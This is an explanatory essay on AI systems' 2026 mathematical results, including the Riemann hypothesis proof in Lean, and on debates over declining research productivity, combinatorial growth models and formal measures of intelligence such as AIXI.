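The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when *n* points are placed on a flat surface. Four points can have five such pairs, if they form two equilateral triangles that share a side. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that for large *n* the maximum number of such pairs grows barely faster than *n*. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved this. *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the model found arrangements with about *n*^(1+ε) pairs, where ε is around 10⁻³⁸.

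That is a tiny improvement, but any fixed ε above zero refutes the conjecture. The mathematician Will Sawin soon raised the exponent to about 1.014. The best proven upper bound is 4/3, so the true limit is still unknown.

The **Jacobian conjecture** concerns rules that use polynomials, such as *x*² + 3*y*, to move every point in a space to a new position. A rule's *Jacobian determinant* measures how much it stretches or squashes the space around each point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial rule can move all the points back. No rule can do that if the first rule sends two points to the same place.

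In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's public model Claude Fable 5 to find a rule that disproves the conjecture in three or more dimensions. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* notes that the formula fits in a single social media post. The two-dimensional case is still open.

In September, OpenAI proved that a fluid flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations can break down in finite time. In the proof, an outside force pushes the fluid until its speed becomes infinite. This was the second solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars.

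People were already working towards a solution. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), Tristan Buckmaster had reported progress with Alpöge hours earlier, building on work that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had begun. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking up the problem after hearing about their method, and that OpenAI denied it. In November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result.

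On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by one unreleased model, and withdrew three the next day. The manuscripts solved or made progress on 372 problems, including the Unique Games Conjecture. By one ranking that Mowshowitz cites, they settled 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and averaged three hours of computing per solution.

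**The Riemann hypothesis.** In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the *zeros* of the zeta function (the points where it equals zero) lie on a single line. The conjecture matters because the zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula estimates 78,628 primes below a million, and the true number is 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of the number one counts up to.

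AI approached a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in stages. In August an Anthropic model raised the share of zeros known to lie on the critical line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that October's release included a proof that every zero is within 3/8 of the line. Before that, mathematicians knew only that every zero is less than 1/2 away. On 20 November Alpöge released a full proof he had found with Claude. It consists of 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, in 175,187 files.

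Alpöge played a substantial part. In a letter quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he describes steering Claude towards a promising combination of ideas before it "far outpaced" him near the end. They started from an argument that Sergei Stepanov had used on a similar problem about different number systems. Nobody had known how to adapt it to whole numbers, because one step needs something like the derivative of a whole number. Claude suggested replacing that step with a long chain of operations from another part of number theory.

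### Why had people not found these results?

The first cause is a wrong belief shared by most experts. Aaronson points out that people had spent most of their time on the unit distance problem trying to prove Erdős right. Mathematicians likewise published several proofs of the Jacobian conjecture that each contained a subtle error. Someone who expects a statement to be true has little reason to spend years looking for a counterexample. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a similar case in computer science.

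The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* describes how the mathematician Xiao Ma got the already public ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce the unit distance disproof. Ma told it that a disproof existed, asked for some profound ideas, and then asked it to develop one of them. The model could therefore carry out the argument once it was told which answer to aim for, which suggests how much that information matters.

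Choosing which idea to develop may have been a further hint, since Ma could have known which one worked. Nobody can now run the same test on experts who haven't heard the answer. But people did make quick progress once they knew that Erdős was wrong. Besides Sawin's improvement, a mostly human team soon disproved another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products. Erdős and Endre Szemerédi had conjectured that every large set of numbers must have nearly as many different sums or products as possible. The numbers from 1 to 10, for example, give only 19 different sums when added in pairs, but 42 different products when multiplied. The AI's work on unit distances inspired the disproof.

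A second cause is that people had searched too little. There are few research mathematicians, and each can try only a few ideas at a time. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the model behind August's result on the zeta function first tried 650 ideas that failed. A person who spent a month on each would need 54 years. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that earlier in 2026 a version of Astra produced new results on ten major topics with about $2,000 worth of computing. Two public models later reproduced one of those results, which suggests that nobody had asked these models the right question before.

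Some problems required a good idea of where to look, because more hours of blind search would not have been enough. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao writes that the counterexample's formula is very quick to check but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

The third cause is that the necessary methods came from distant fields. The unit distance problem belongs to discrete geometry, but the disproof uses algebraic number theory, which few specialists in discrete geometry know well. Another example, from quantum computing, is one of Astra's ten results. It concerns games in which two players share linked quantum particles but cannot communicate, and shows that if they can't be certain of winning one game, their chance of winning many at once falls exponentially with the number of games. Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum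 Parallel Repetition*, writes that the model started from Yuen's work and overcame the limitations of that work with techniques that specialists in other areas probably already knew.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis seems to draw on even more fields. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador used software to compare five proofs written in Lean. The Riemann proof had steps in 12 of 35 fields of mathematics, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields, both the highest figures of the five. However, Zador is not a mathematician and sorted the steps automatically, partly by file name. At 17 million lines, the proof also has more chances to draw on other fields than a short one would, and Alpöge suspects that most of it is unnecessary.

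The fourth cause is length. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the proof would fill about 60,000 printed pages. At ten pages a day, a person would need more than 16 years to read it. No single person could have written a proof this long and kept track of how its parts fit together.

| Result | What probably held people back | Main evidence |
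|---|---|---|
| Unit distance disproof | Wrong shared belief, distant methods | Most people tried to prove the conjecture |
| Jacobian counterexample | Wrong shared belief, too little search | The answer is a short formula |
| Navier–Stokes | Too little search | People had already begun a promising approach |
| Quantum games | Distant methods | The proof extends a specialist's own work |
| Riemann hypothesis | Distant methods, perhaps length | 12 fields and about 60,000 pages |

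These causes overlap, and which one applied in a given case is sometimes a guess. For example, a wider search might have turned up the methods that came from other fields. Lack of time is a resource limit, while the difficulty of knowing many fields well is partly a limit of the reasoner. A wrong belief is neither kind of limit, since anyone can drop it.

None of the cases so far is a clear example of cognitive closure. In March 2026 Tao had said that the Riemann hypothesis would probably need a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. Zador reports that, as far as mathematicians can tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. But they do not yet understand all of it, so this assessment could change.

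### The problems that AI did not solve

The October model solved or made progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems (roughly 9%). Successes also get more attention than failures. Aaronson notes that OpenAI had given its earlier model hundreds of other problems that the model did not solve, and adds that the same is true of people.

Some of the remaining problems may have no solution from the standard axioms, but one failed attempt with one prompt is very weak evidence of that. When OpenAI announced Astra's ten results, its researcher Noam Brown said they had tried other major problems without success and had solved no Millennium Prize Problem. By the end of November, AI had helped to solve two.

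Experts were also bad at guessing which problems would stay out of reach. In October, Tao speculated that people and AI together might make further progress on the Riemann hypothesis around 2050. The proof came about five weeks later. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

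The search for unusual elliptic curves is a better example of what is still hard for AI. An *elliptic curve* is the set of points that satisfy an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2. Mathematicians look for points on it whose coordinates are whole numbers or fractions. One such point is (3, 5), since 25 = 27 − 2. The line that just touches the curve there meets it again at another, (129/100, 383/1000). Repeating this step from each new point gives infinitely many.

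The *rank* of a curve is the number of independent starting points needed to generate all the others, apart from a finite number of exceptions. The curve above has rank 1. Curves of high rank are hard to find. *Matematycy bili ten rekord latami. Claude potrzebował kilku dni* (Spider's Web, 2026) gives the dates of the records.

| Year | Highest known rank, at least | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 28 | Noam Elkies |
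| 2024 | 29 | Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun |
| 20 August 2026 | 30 | Alpöge and Ava Howell, with Claude |
| 23 August 2026 | 31 | Alpöge and Howell, with Claude |
| October 2026 | 32 | Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li |

Claude broke an old record twice in four days with what Bischoff (2026), in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve*, calls a relatively simple prompt. Elkies and his colleagues then took the record back, as theHigherGeometer (2026) announced on 17 October. Quanta Magazine reported in November that AI assisted the searches that raised the record from 29 to 32, but that these searches relied on a technique Elkies had developed in 2006. The models made an existing method work better but did not find one that made the problem easy.

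This doesn't show that 32 is near the highest possible rank, and nobody knows whether there is one. In 2016 Jennifer Park, Bjorn Poonen and colleagues gave a statistical argument that only finitely many curves have a rank above 21. If they are right, there is a highest rank, and it is a limit of the domain. But their argument is not a proof and doesn't give the highest rank. A better search method could still find a curve of rank 33, just as better methods broke every earlier record.

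### Can mathematicians understand the new proofs?

People quickly understood the shorter results. Experts checked the unit distance disproof, rewrote it more clearly and improved on it. Anyone who knows some algebra can check the Jacobian counterexample. In those cases people had been unable to find the answer but could follow it once they saw it.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is much harder to follow, but Lean can confirm that it is correct without anyone understanding it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called the *kernel* checks every step against basic rules of logic. Programmers have written several independent versions of the kernel, and an error in one is unlikely to appear in the others. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds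 that two of the checkers used on this proof have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. The organisations behind Lean and its main library also confirmed that the code proves Riemann's actual statement.

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London says that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026). Tao told reporters that mathematicians had learned "almost nothing mathematically" from the proof, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that even Alpöge does not yet understand every argument in it.

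Alpöge's code settles whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, which people had been unable to do since 1859. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that the code is not a proof, because a proof has to be something people can share and learn from. Mathematicians do want more than a "yes", and this definition describes what they are missing.

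Poor writing makes AI mathematics papers harder to understand. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes many of them as "almost impenetrable to human minds". A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. A reader who gets stuck in such a paper can't tell whether the idea is too hard or the explanation is bad.

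Long proofs are not always beyond people either, because people can divide up the work. The classification of finite simple groups, a major result of twentieth-century algebra, originally took about a hundred mathematicians more than 10,000 pages to prove. Specialists know how the main parts of the proof fit together, even if hardly anyone has read them all. Tao wants mathematicians to put more effort into digesting proofs like this and finding each result's "right proof rather than its first proof".

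A short proof may not always exist. Suppose a computer could calculate, from a statement's length, a maximum length for its shortest proof, if it has one. The computer could then search all texts up to that length to find out whether the statement has a proof. That would solve the halting problem, which no computer can do. So some fairly short statements have proofs, but only proofs too long for anyone to read. For a given set of axioms, this is a limit of mathematics itself, although new axioms can make some of the proofs shorter.

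The Riemann hypothesis may well have a much shorter proof. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Maria Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released a 940-page draft that takes a completely different approach. He had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes a news report in which Brian Conrad of Stanford, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, calls the draft credible and without major gaps. Masullo says it is unfinished and still needs many corrections. If it is right, one person with enough time and the right idea could prove the hypothesis.

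## Are discoveries running out, or only getting harder for people to reach?

AI models solved hundreds of open mathematical problems in 2026, so mathematics had clearly not run out of discoveries when people got stuck. It is less clear whether other sciences have many important discoveries left. Some scientists think people have already made most of them, and economists have found that each advance takes far more research than it used to. But that increase doesn't by itself show that few discoveries remain, because human limits could also make discoveries harder to reach.

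### Is the supply of important discoveries finite?

The American physicist Richard Feynman thought people would discover the basic laws of nature only once, a point he compared to the discovery of America in *The Character of Physical Law* (1965). He expected the search to end either because people had learned all the laws, or because experiments had become so expensive, and their results so minor, that progress got slower and less interesting.

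The science journalist John Horgan extended this view to the rest of science in *The End of Science* (1996). He argued that evolution, relativity, quantum mechanics and the Big Bang are correct in outline, so future scientists will mostly fill in details. He thought the deepest remaining questions would attract only theories that nobody can test, such as string theory. In 2002 he bet the physicist Michio Kaku $1,000 that by 2020 nobody would have won a Nobel Prize for a unified theory of all the forces, and Horgan won. His win is weak evidence for his view, because we would expect the same result if a unified theory were merely hard to find. Two years after Horgan's book, astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and nobody has yet explained why.

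In a 2010 essay, the physicist Sean Carroll made the narrower, better-supported claim that people completely understand the laws underlying the physics of everyday life. Tables, air and brains consist of electrons, protons and neutrons, which affect one another through a few known forces. If an unknown particle also pushed electrons around enough to matter in a brain, then according to quantum field theory the same interaction would let colliding electrons create that particle. Physicists have smashed ordinary particles together at enormous energies without finding such a particle. Any particle they have missed must be too heavy, too short-lived or too weakly connected to ordinary matter to affect daily life.

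People have been wrong about this before. In 1894 the American physicist Albert Michelson thought most of the great principles of physics had probably been firmly established, but radioactivity, quantum theory and relativity all followed within about ten years. Unlike Michelson, who had no way of telling what physicists might have missed, Carroll shows where undiscovered particles could still be. His argument would fail only if quantum field theory were wrong at everyday energies. He does not claim that anyone understands everything these laws produce, such as the workings of a cell.

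In *The Limits of Science* (1984), the philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued that science cannot run out of questions, because each answer raises new ones. For example, nobody could ask what holds the atomic nucleus together until physicists had discovered that atoms have one. Rescher still expected progress to slow. He thought the number of first-rate findings grows only with the logarithm of effort, so each tenfold increase in effort would add about the same number of findings.

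David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* that explanations can keep improving forever. In his view, every theory leaves something unexplained, and solving that problem reveals a deeper one. Even a complete list of fundamental laws would not explain why those laws hold and not others.

Horgan could reply that the new questions may matter less than the old ones, and neither Rescher nor Deutsch can prove otherwise. But much of the disagreement is about which discoveries are supposed to run out. The number of fundamental laws may well be finite, and people may already know all those that affect daily life. There is much more to learn about the consequences of those laws, just as there is far more to learn about chess than its rules.

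### How much research does each advance take?

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much progress each researcher produces. They used an equation found in many theories of economic growth:

$$g = \alpha \times S$$

Here *g* is the growth rate of whatever the research improves, *S* is the effective number of researchers, and α is research productivity. If α stayed constant, doubling the effective number of researchers would double the growth rate. To estimate *S*, the team divided spending on research by the wage of a skilled worker, so that higher pay would not count as more research.

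The number of transistors that fit in a given area of a computer chip has doubled about every two years, a steady growth rate of about 35% a year. Compared with the early 1970s, the industry needs over 18 times as many researchers to keep up that pace, so research productivity has halved about once a decade.

Figures for a whole economy could be misleading, because a growing economy makes more kinds of product and may spread its researchers more thinly. So the team also looked at single products and individual firms, and found falling research productivity in crop yields and medicine too.

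The result depends on measuring progress in percentages, and Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why that should be the benchmark. Suppose a chip starts with one unit of transistor density. The first doubling adds one unit. After twenty doublings over forty years, the next adds about a million. With 18 times as many researchers, each now adds about 58,000 times as much density as before. Economists have a good reason to use percentages, since they measure growth in living standards that way. But neither percentages nor absolute gains show how many discoveries remain.

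*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists other objections, including that ideas are becoming cheaper to produce, and notes that these objections have their own critics. The trend also depends on the measure. Publications per researcher, for example, have risen sharply.

Falling research productivity is also poor evidence that a physical limit is near. The research effort needed to improve chips grew 18-fold while transistors still used far more energy than Landauer's minimum.

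### Are papers and patents becoming less disruptive?

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk looked for a slowdown in a different way. As The Economist recounts, they analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents and reported in *Nature* in 2023 that both had become much less *disruptive* since the middle of the twentieth century. They counted a paper as disruptive if later papers cite it without citing the earlier work it was based on. To score a paper, they looked at the papers published in the five years after it. Let *F* be the number of these that cite the paper but none of its references, *B* the number that cite both, and *R* the number that cite only its references. Then

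$$CD = \frac{F - B}{F + B + R}$$

The score runs from −1 to 1. If six later papers cite only the paper, three cite only its references and one cites both, the score is (6 − 1)/10, or 0.5.

If the database has lost the paper's list of references, *B* and *R* become zero, all seven papers that cite it count towards *F*, and the score rises to 1. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, argued that such errors had produced most of the decline. They found 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of exactly 1, which a bug in the plotting software had left out of the original charts. Most of the high-scoring papers and patents they could check had no recorded references. They looked up the original documents for samples of these and found that 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents did have references.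 The errors were more common in older records, so old work looked more disruptive than it was. After they adjusted for records without references, the decline disappeared for papers and shrank for patents.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the critics had used a worse database. About a fifth of the records that Park's team could classify in it were not research, and the full set included obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* children's books. The critics had checked 100 papers by hand. The database that Park's team had used for papers contained 48 of these, with the references recorded correctly for 45. When Park's team applied the critics' statistical model to its own original data, the average disruptiveness score for papers still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. That is nearly the difference between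 the scores of an average paper (0.040) and one that won a Nobel Prize (0.131).

*Nature* published both sides on 12 August 2026. By then the critics had softened their title to "Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption". VUB, the Brussels university where most of the critics work, quotes Vincent Ginis as saying that their result does not show science becoming more groundbreaking either. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, quotes Funk as saying that the only interesting question left is why disruptiveness is declining.

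The patent figures have a separate problem, because the original analysis left out citations to patents from before 1976. As a result, many patents from around 1980 seemed to build on nothing. *Is There a Secular Decline in Disruptive Patents?* (2023), by Macher, Rutzer and Weder, corrects for this. According to the University of Basel's *Research has lost none of its innovative drive*, the correction lowers the average score for 1980 from 0.39 to 0.09. By 2005 the average had fallen only to 0.04, and the number of highly disruptive patents had grown over the long run.

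Citation habits could also lower disruptiveness scores. As more work appears, authors have more to cite, so they are more likely to cite both a paper and one of its references. The Economist reports that Alexander Petersen and colleagues adjusted for this and found that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015.

*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which found a decline. Park, Leahey and Funk co-wrote it, so the list is not a neutral review. But some of the studies didn't use citations, so missing references can't explain the declines they found in the wording of patents, the features of cars and phones, and Japanese woodblock prints. The decline is probably real, but smaller than the 2023 paper reported.

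A real decline would not necessarily mean that less is left to discover. Wu and colleagues cite Li and colleagues' analysis of 41 million papers, in which the share of disruptive papers fell from almost 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020. But the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same, because total output grew so much. Disruptiveness also rose in some young or fast-changing fields, including AI research after 2014 and fetal surgery. These patterns suggest that fields often become less disruptive as they age, while new fields keep opening up.

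### Easy finds or longer training?

One explanation for falling research productivity is that people make the easy discoveries first, which economists call *fishing out*. Early chemists found elements in ordinary rocks and air. The heaviest known element, oganesson, took a particle accelerator to make, and its atoms last less than a thousandth of a second. Fishing out is a limit of the domain, since a more intelligent chemist would face the same list of elements.

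Another explanation is that as knowledge grows, new researchers have more to learn before they can contribute. Benjamin Jones (2008) calls this the burden of knowledge in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*. People can respond by studying for longer, which leaves less time for research, or by specialising more narrowly, which makes them depend on others. The burden is a limit of the reasoner, because it comes from how slowly people learn and how long they live.

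Jones tested the idea on US patents from 1975 to 1999, and found the ages of about 55,000 inventors through a public website. He found three trends:

- The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33.
- The average age at a first patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade, among people who started between 25 and 35.
- Inventors working alone became about 6% less likely per decade to switch fields between one patent and the next.

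Longer training together with narrower expertise is hard to explain unless there is more to learn than before, because people who study for longer should otherwise end up with broader knowledge. Each trend on its own could have another explanation. For example, cheaper communication could make teams larger, and the inventors whose ages Jones found were not a random sample.

Drug patents had 2.91 inventors on average and patents for amusement devices had 1.41, yet inventors in nearly every field got their first patent at about 29. Jones argues that fewer people would enter drug research if it took many more years of study for the same income, so drug inventors study for about as long as other inventors and each learn a smaller part of the field.

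Economic growth alone can't show which explanation is right. In Jones's model, long-run productivity growth is

$$g = \frac{(1-\sigma)\,n}{1 - \chi + w}$$

where *n* is the growth rate of the number of researchers and σ measures how much they duplicate one another's work. The effect of existing discoveries on the search for new ones is χ, which is negative if ideas are being fished out. The last term, *w*, is the drag from narrower expertise. Suppose the number of researchers grows by 2% a year and nobody duplicates anything. Strong fishing out with no burden (χ = −1, *w* = 0) gives growth of 1% a year. So does a heavy burden with no fishing out (χ = 0, *w* = 1).

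Young fields don't settle the question either, because researchers in them have less to learn but also more easy discoveries left to make. A better test would change how much people must learn without changing what there is to discover. Something like this happened around 1990, when the collapse of the Soviet Union suddenly gave Western mathematicians access to decades of Soviet work. Ajay Agrawal, Avi Goldfarb and Florenta Teodoridis found that team sizes then grew most in the areas where Soviet mathematicians had been strongest. This supports the idea that the burden of knowledge leads people to work in teams, but it doesn't show how much of the fall in productivity the burden explains.

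The burden can also shrink. Jones suggests that a scientific revolution could simplify what students must learn. James Clerk Maxwell first wrote his theory of electromagnetism as twenty equations, and Oliver Heaviside reduced them to the four that students learn today.

### Too many combinations to test

Many new ideas combine old ones. The printing press, for example, brought together movable type, paper, ink and the wine press. If every new idea can become part of later ones, the number of possible combinations quickly becomes enormous.

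*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives an example with 100 ideas, which can form 4,950 pairs. Most pairs are useless, like chicken ice cream, but in this example 1% work. Testing every pair therefore adds 49 ideas. The resulting 149 ideas form 11,026 pairs, of which 6,076 are new, and testing those adds another 61 ideas. The table continues the calculation and compares it with a case where researchers can test only 10,000 pairs per round.

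| Round | Ideas at the start, if researchers test every pair | Untested pairs | Ideas at the start, if they test at most 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 100 |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 149 |
| 3 | 210 | 10,919 | 210 |
| 4 | 319 | 28,776 | 310 |
| 5 | 607 | 133,200 | 410 |
| 6 | 1,939 | 1,694,970 | 510 |
| 7 | 18,889 | about 177 million | 610 |

From the third round on, the researchers with limited capacity gain 100 ideas per round, however many untested pairs pile up. This illustrates the main point of Martin Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998), that growth is ultimately limited by how fast people can turn possible ideas into usable ones, not by how many they can think of. More laboratories or faster tests would raise this limit, so it is a resource limit.

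In Weitzman's account, an idea either works or doesn't. In *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022), Charles Jones (Bloom's co-author, not Benjamin Jones) asks how good the best idea is. He treats each idea as a recipe that includes or leaves out each of *N* ingredients, which gives 2ᴺ possible recipes. The quality of each recipe is random, and people use only the best one they have found.

To see what happens, suppose that the quality of a recipe is the number of heads someone tosses in a row before the first tail. About one recipe in 2 scores at least 1, one in 4 at least 2, and one in 1,024 at least 10. Ten ingredients make 1,024 recipes, and the best will score about 10. Twenty ingredients make about a million recipes, with a best score of about 20, and thirty make about a billion, with a best score of about 30. A thousand times as many recipes add only ten points. In general, if very good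 recipes are rare in this way, the best of *K* recipes scores about

$$\frac{\ln K}{\theta}$$

where a larger θ means that high scores are rarer. In the coin example θ is ln 2, so the best score is about *N*.

If the number of recipes doubles every year, the best score rises by about one point a year, which is a shrinking percentage gain. For steady percentage growth, the number of *ingredients* must grow by a constant percentage. If it grows by 2% a year, the best recipe gets about 2% better each year. In Jones's model, this requires the number of researchers to keep growing.

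The model therefore produces the same fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured, even though its supply of recipes never runs out and nobody has to study for longer. Productivity falls only because new recipes, which are as good on average as the old ones, have to beat a higher record.

Jones also proves that after *K* recipes, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is about 1/*K*, whatever the distribution of quality, even if quality has a maximum. Suppose recipes score anywhere from 0 to 1 with equal probability. After a thousand recipes, the next has about a one in a thousand chance of setting a record, the same as in a domain with no maximum. So we can't tell whether a domain has a maximum from how rare breakthroughs have become, but their size is more informative. In this example, each new record closes half of the remaining gap to 1 on average, so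 the gains shrink. In the coin example, each record adds about two points on average, however high the previous one was.

Samuel Kortum's earlier model, from 1997, assumes that outstanding recipes are much more common than in Charles Jones's model, so doubling the number of recipes always improves the best one by the same percentage. Kortum's model predicts a constant flow of valuable ideas, because each one is a large improvement, while Jones's predicts a growing flow of smaller ones. Jones argues that the rising numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic papers favour his model, but the steady number of highly disruptive papers fits Kortum's better.

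Both models assume that researchers draw recipes at random. In Charles Jones's model, they would also have to assess an impossibly large number of them. With 300 ingredients there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ recipes, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. In practice researchers have to rule out whole groups of recipes without trying them, so they need good theories as well as time in the laboratory.

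### What would happen once AI does the research?

The explanations predict different results if AI takes over most research.

| Main obstacle | Type of limit | What to expect from AI |
|---|---|---|
| People have made the easy discoveries | Domain | Some gain at first, then fewer discoveries per unit of computing as AI works through a field |
| Each researcher has too much to learn | Reasoner | A large jump, especially for results that combine distant fields |
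| There are too many combinations to test | Resource | Fast progress where tests are cheap, as in mathematics, and slow progress where they need long experiments |

AI could remove much of the burden of knowledge. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) points out that an AI system never has to relearn what it knows. A company can copy a trained model, while each new human researcher has to start from the beginning. But *The Agentification of Scientific Research* (2026) notes that much research experience, such as intermediate results, never gets into papers, so a model that has read every paper would still lack it.

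The mathematical results of 2026 fit the burden of knowledge well, because several of them combined methods from distant fields. But they also fit a shortage of testing, because the AI models searched much more than people had and software could easily check many of their proofs. The results don't show how fast AI will keep making discoveries, because the models started with a backlog of problems built up over decades. A better sign of that pace would be one model's success rate, with a fixed amount of computing per problem, on new problems of similar importance posed each year.

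AI also allows an experiment that nobody could run on people. Researchers could train one model on a single specialty and another on all of science, then give both the same problems and the same amount of computing. If the specialist made nearly as many discoveries as the generalist, lack of breadth would not be the main obstacle. If the generalist did much better, the burden of knowledge would explain a good part of the difficulty people have had making discoveries.

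Adding more AI researchers will help less if they all think alike. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* cites evidence that leading models from four companies tend to make the same mistakes in chemistry and physics, with correlations above 0.8. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) cites a finding by Hao and colleagues that scientists who adopt AI collectively study a narrower range of topics. Such overlap would raise σ in Benjamin Jones's equation. Suppose the number of researchers, human and artificial, grew by 20% a year and the denominator were 2. Productivity would grow by 10% a year with no duplication (σ = 0), but by only 1% with σ at 0.9.

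## Is there a highest possible level of intelligence?

If AI takes over research, the pace of discovery will depend partly on how intelligent AI can become. Whether intelligence has a maximum depends on how one measures it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet notes that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected some 70 definitions and condensed them into one, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

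Some measures of intelligence have a ceiling by definition. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Hector Zenil of King's College London describes superintelligence as flawless at finding the key features of data and at predicting whatever is predictable, a standard that nothing can exceed. Sam Altman of OpenAI has suggested a measure with no ceiling, writing that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into it. By that measure, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount, and only a shortage of resources can stop the rise. A model that took 10²⁷ operations to train would score 27, and a computer that had used the whole visible universe since the Big Bang would score about 120.

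Mike Brock quotes Altman in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (Notes from the Circus) and objects that nobody has shown that intelligence comes in quantities. A numerical scale of intelligence is only meaningful if the step from 27 to 28 adds as much intelligence as the step from 119 to 120. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) also reject a single line from less to more intelligent, because AI is superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others. Without such a line, different minds could be best at different tasks, and finding an overall maximum would require deciding how much each task counts.

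### An average over every computable world

Legg and Hutter proposed a way to do this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They imagined putting an agent into every environment that a computer could simulate, where it acts, observes what happens and receives rewards. Its score is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here π is the agent's rule for choosing what to do, given everything that has happened so far. *E* is the set of computable environments, and μ is one of them. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, the same kind of complexity used in Chaitin's theorem. Simpler environments count for more, so one with a 10-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of one with a 20-bit program.

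The weights add up to at most 1, so no score can be higher than 1. The real maximum is lower, because no agent can perform perfectly in every environment. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors and cannot change its choice. In one environment only the left door leads to a reward, and in another only the right door does. If the agent has no information about which environment it is in, it cannot be sure of getting the reward.

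Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible score, which he called *AIXI*. It works as follows.

1. List every program that could be producing the observations and rewards, and give a program of *n* bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ.
2. Drop the programs that contradict what has happened so far.
3. For each possible plan, work out the total reward that each remaining program predicts, and take the weighted average.
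4. Carry out the first action of the best plan, observe the result and start again from step 2.

For example, suppose only two programs remain, a 10-bit program in which only lever A pays out and a 13-bit program in which only lever B does. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so if AIXI can pull only once, it chooses A unless B would pay more than eight times as much. If it can pull many times, trying B could also reveal which program is right, and AIXI's calculation includes the value of that knowledge.

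The first two steps come from a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, and they show a limit to how fast anyone can learn. Suppose a program of *n* bits produces an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, and a predictor always guesses the digit with more weight behind it. Each wrong guess eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The true program starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ and is never eliminated, so the predictor makes at most *n* mistakes in total. No other predictor has a much better worst case. For any predictor, there is some string of *n* digits on which every guess is wrong, and a program only slightly longer than *n* bits can print it.

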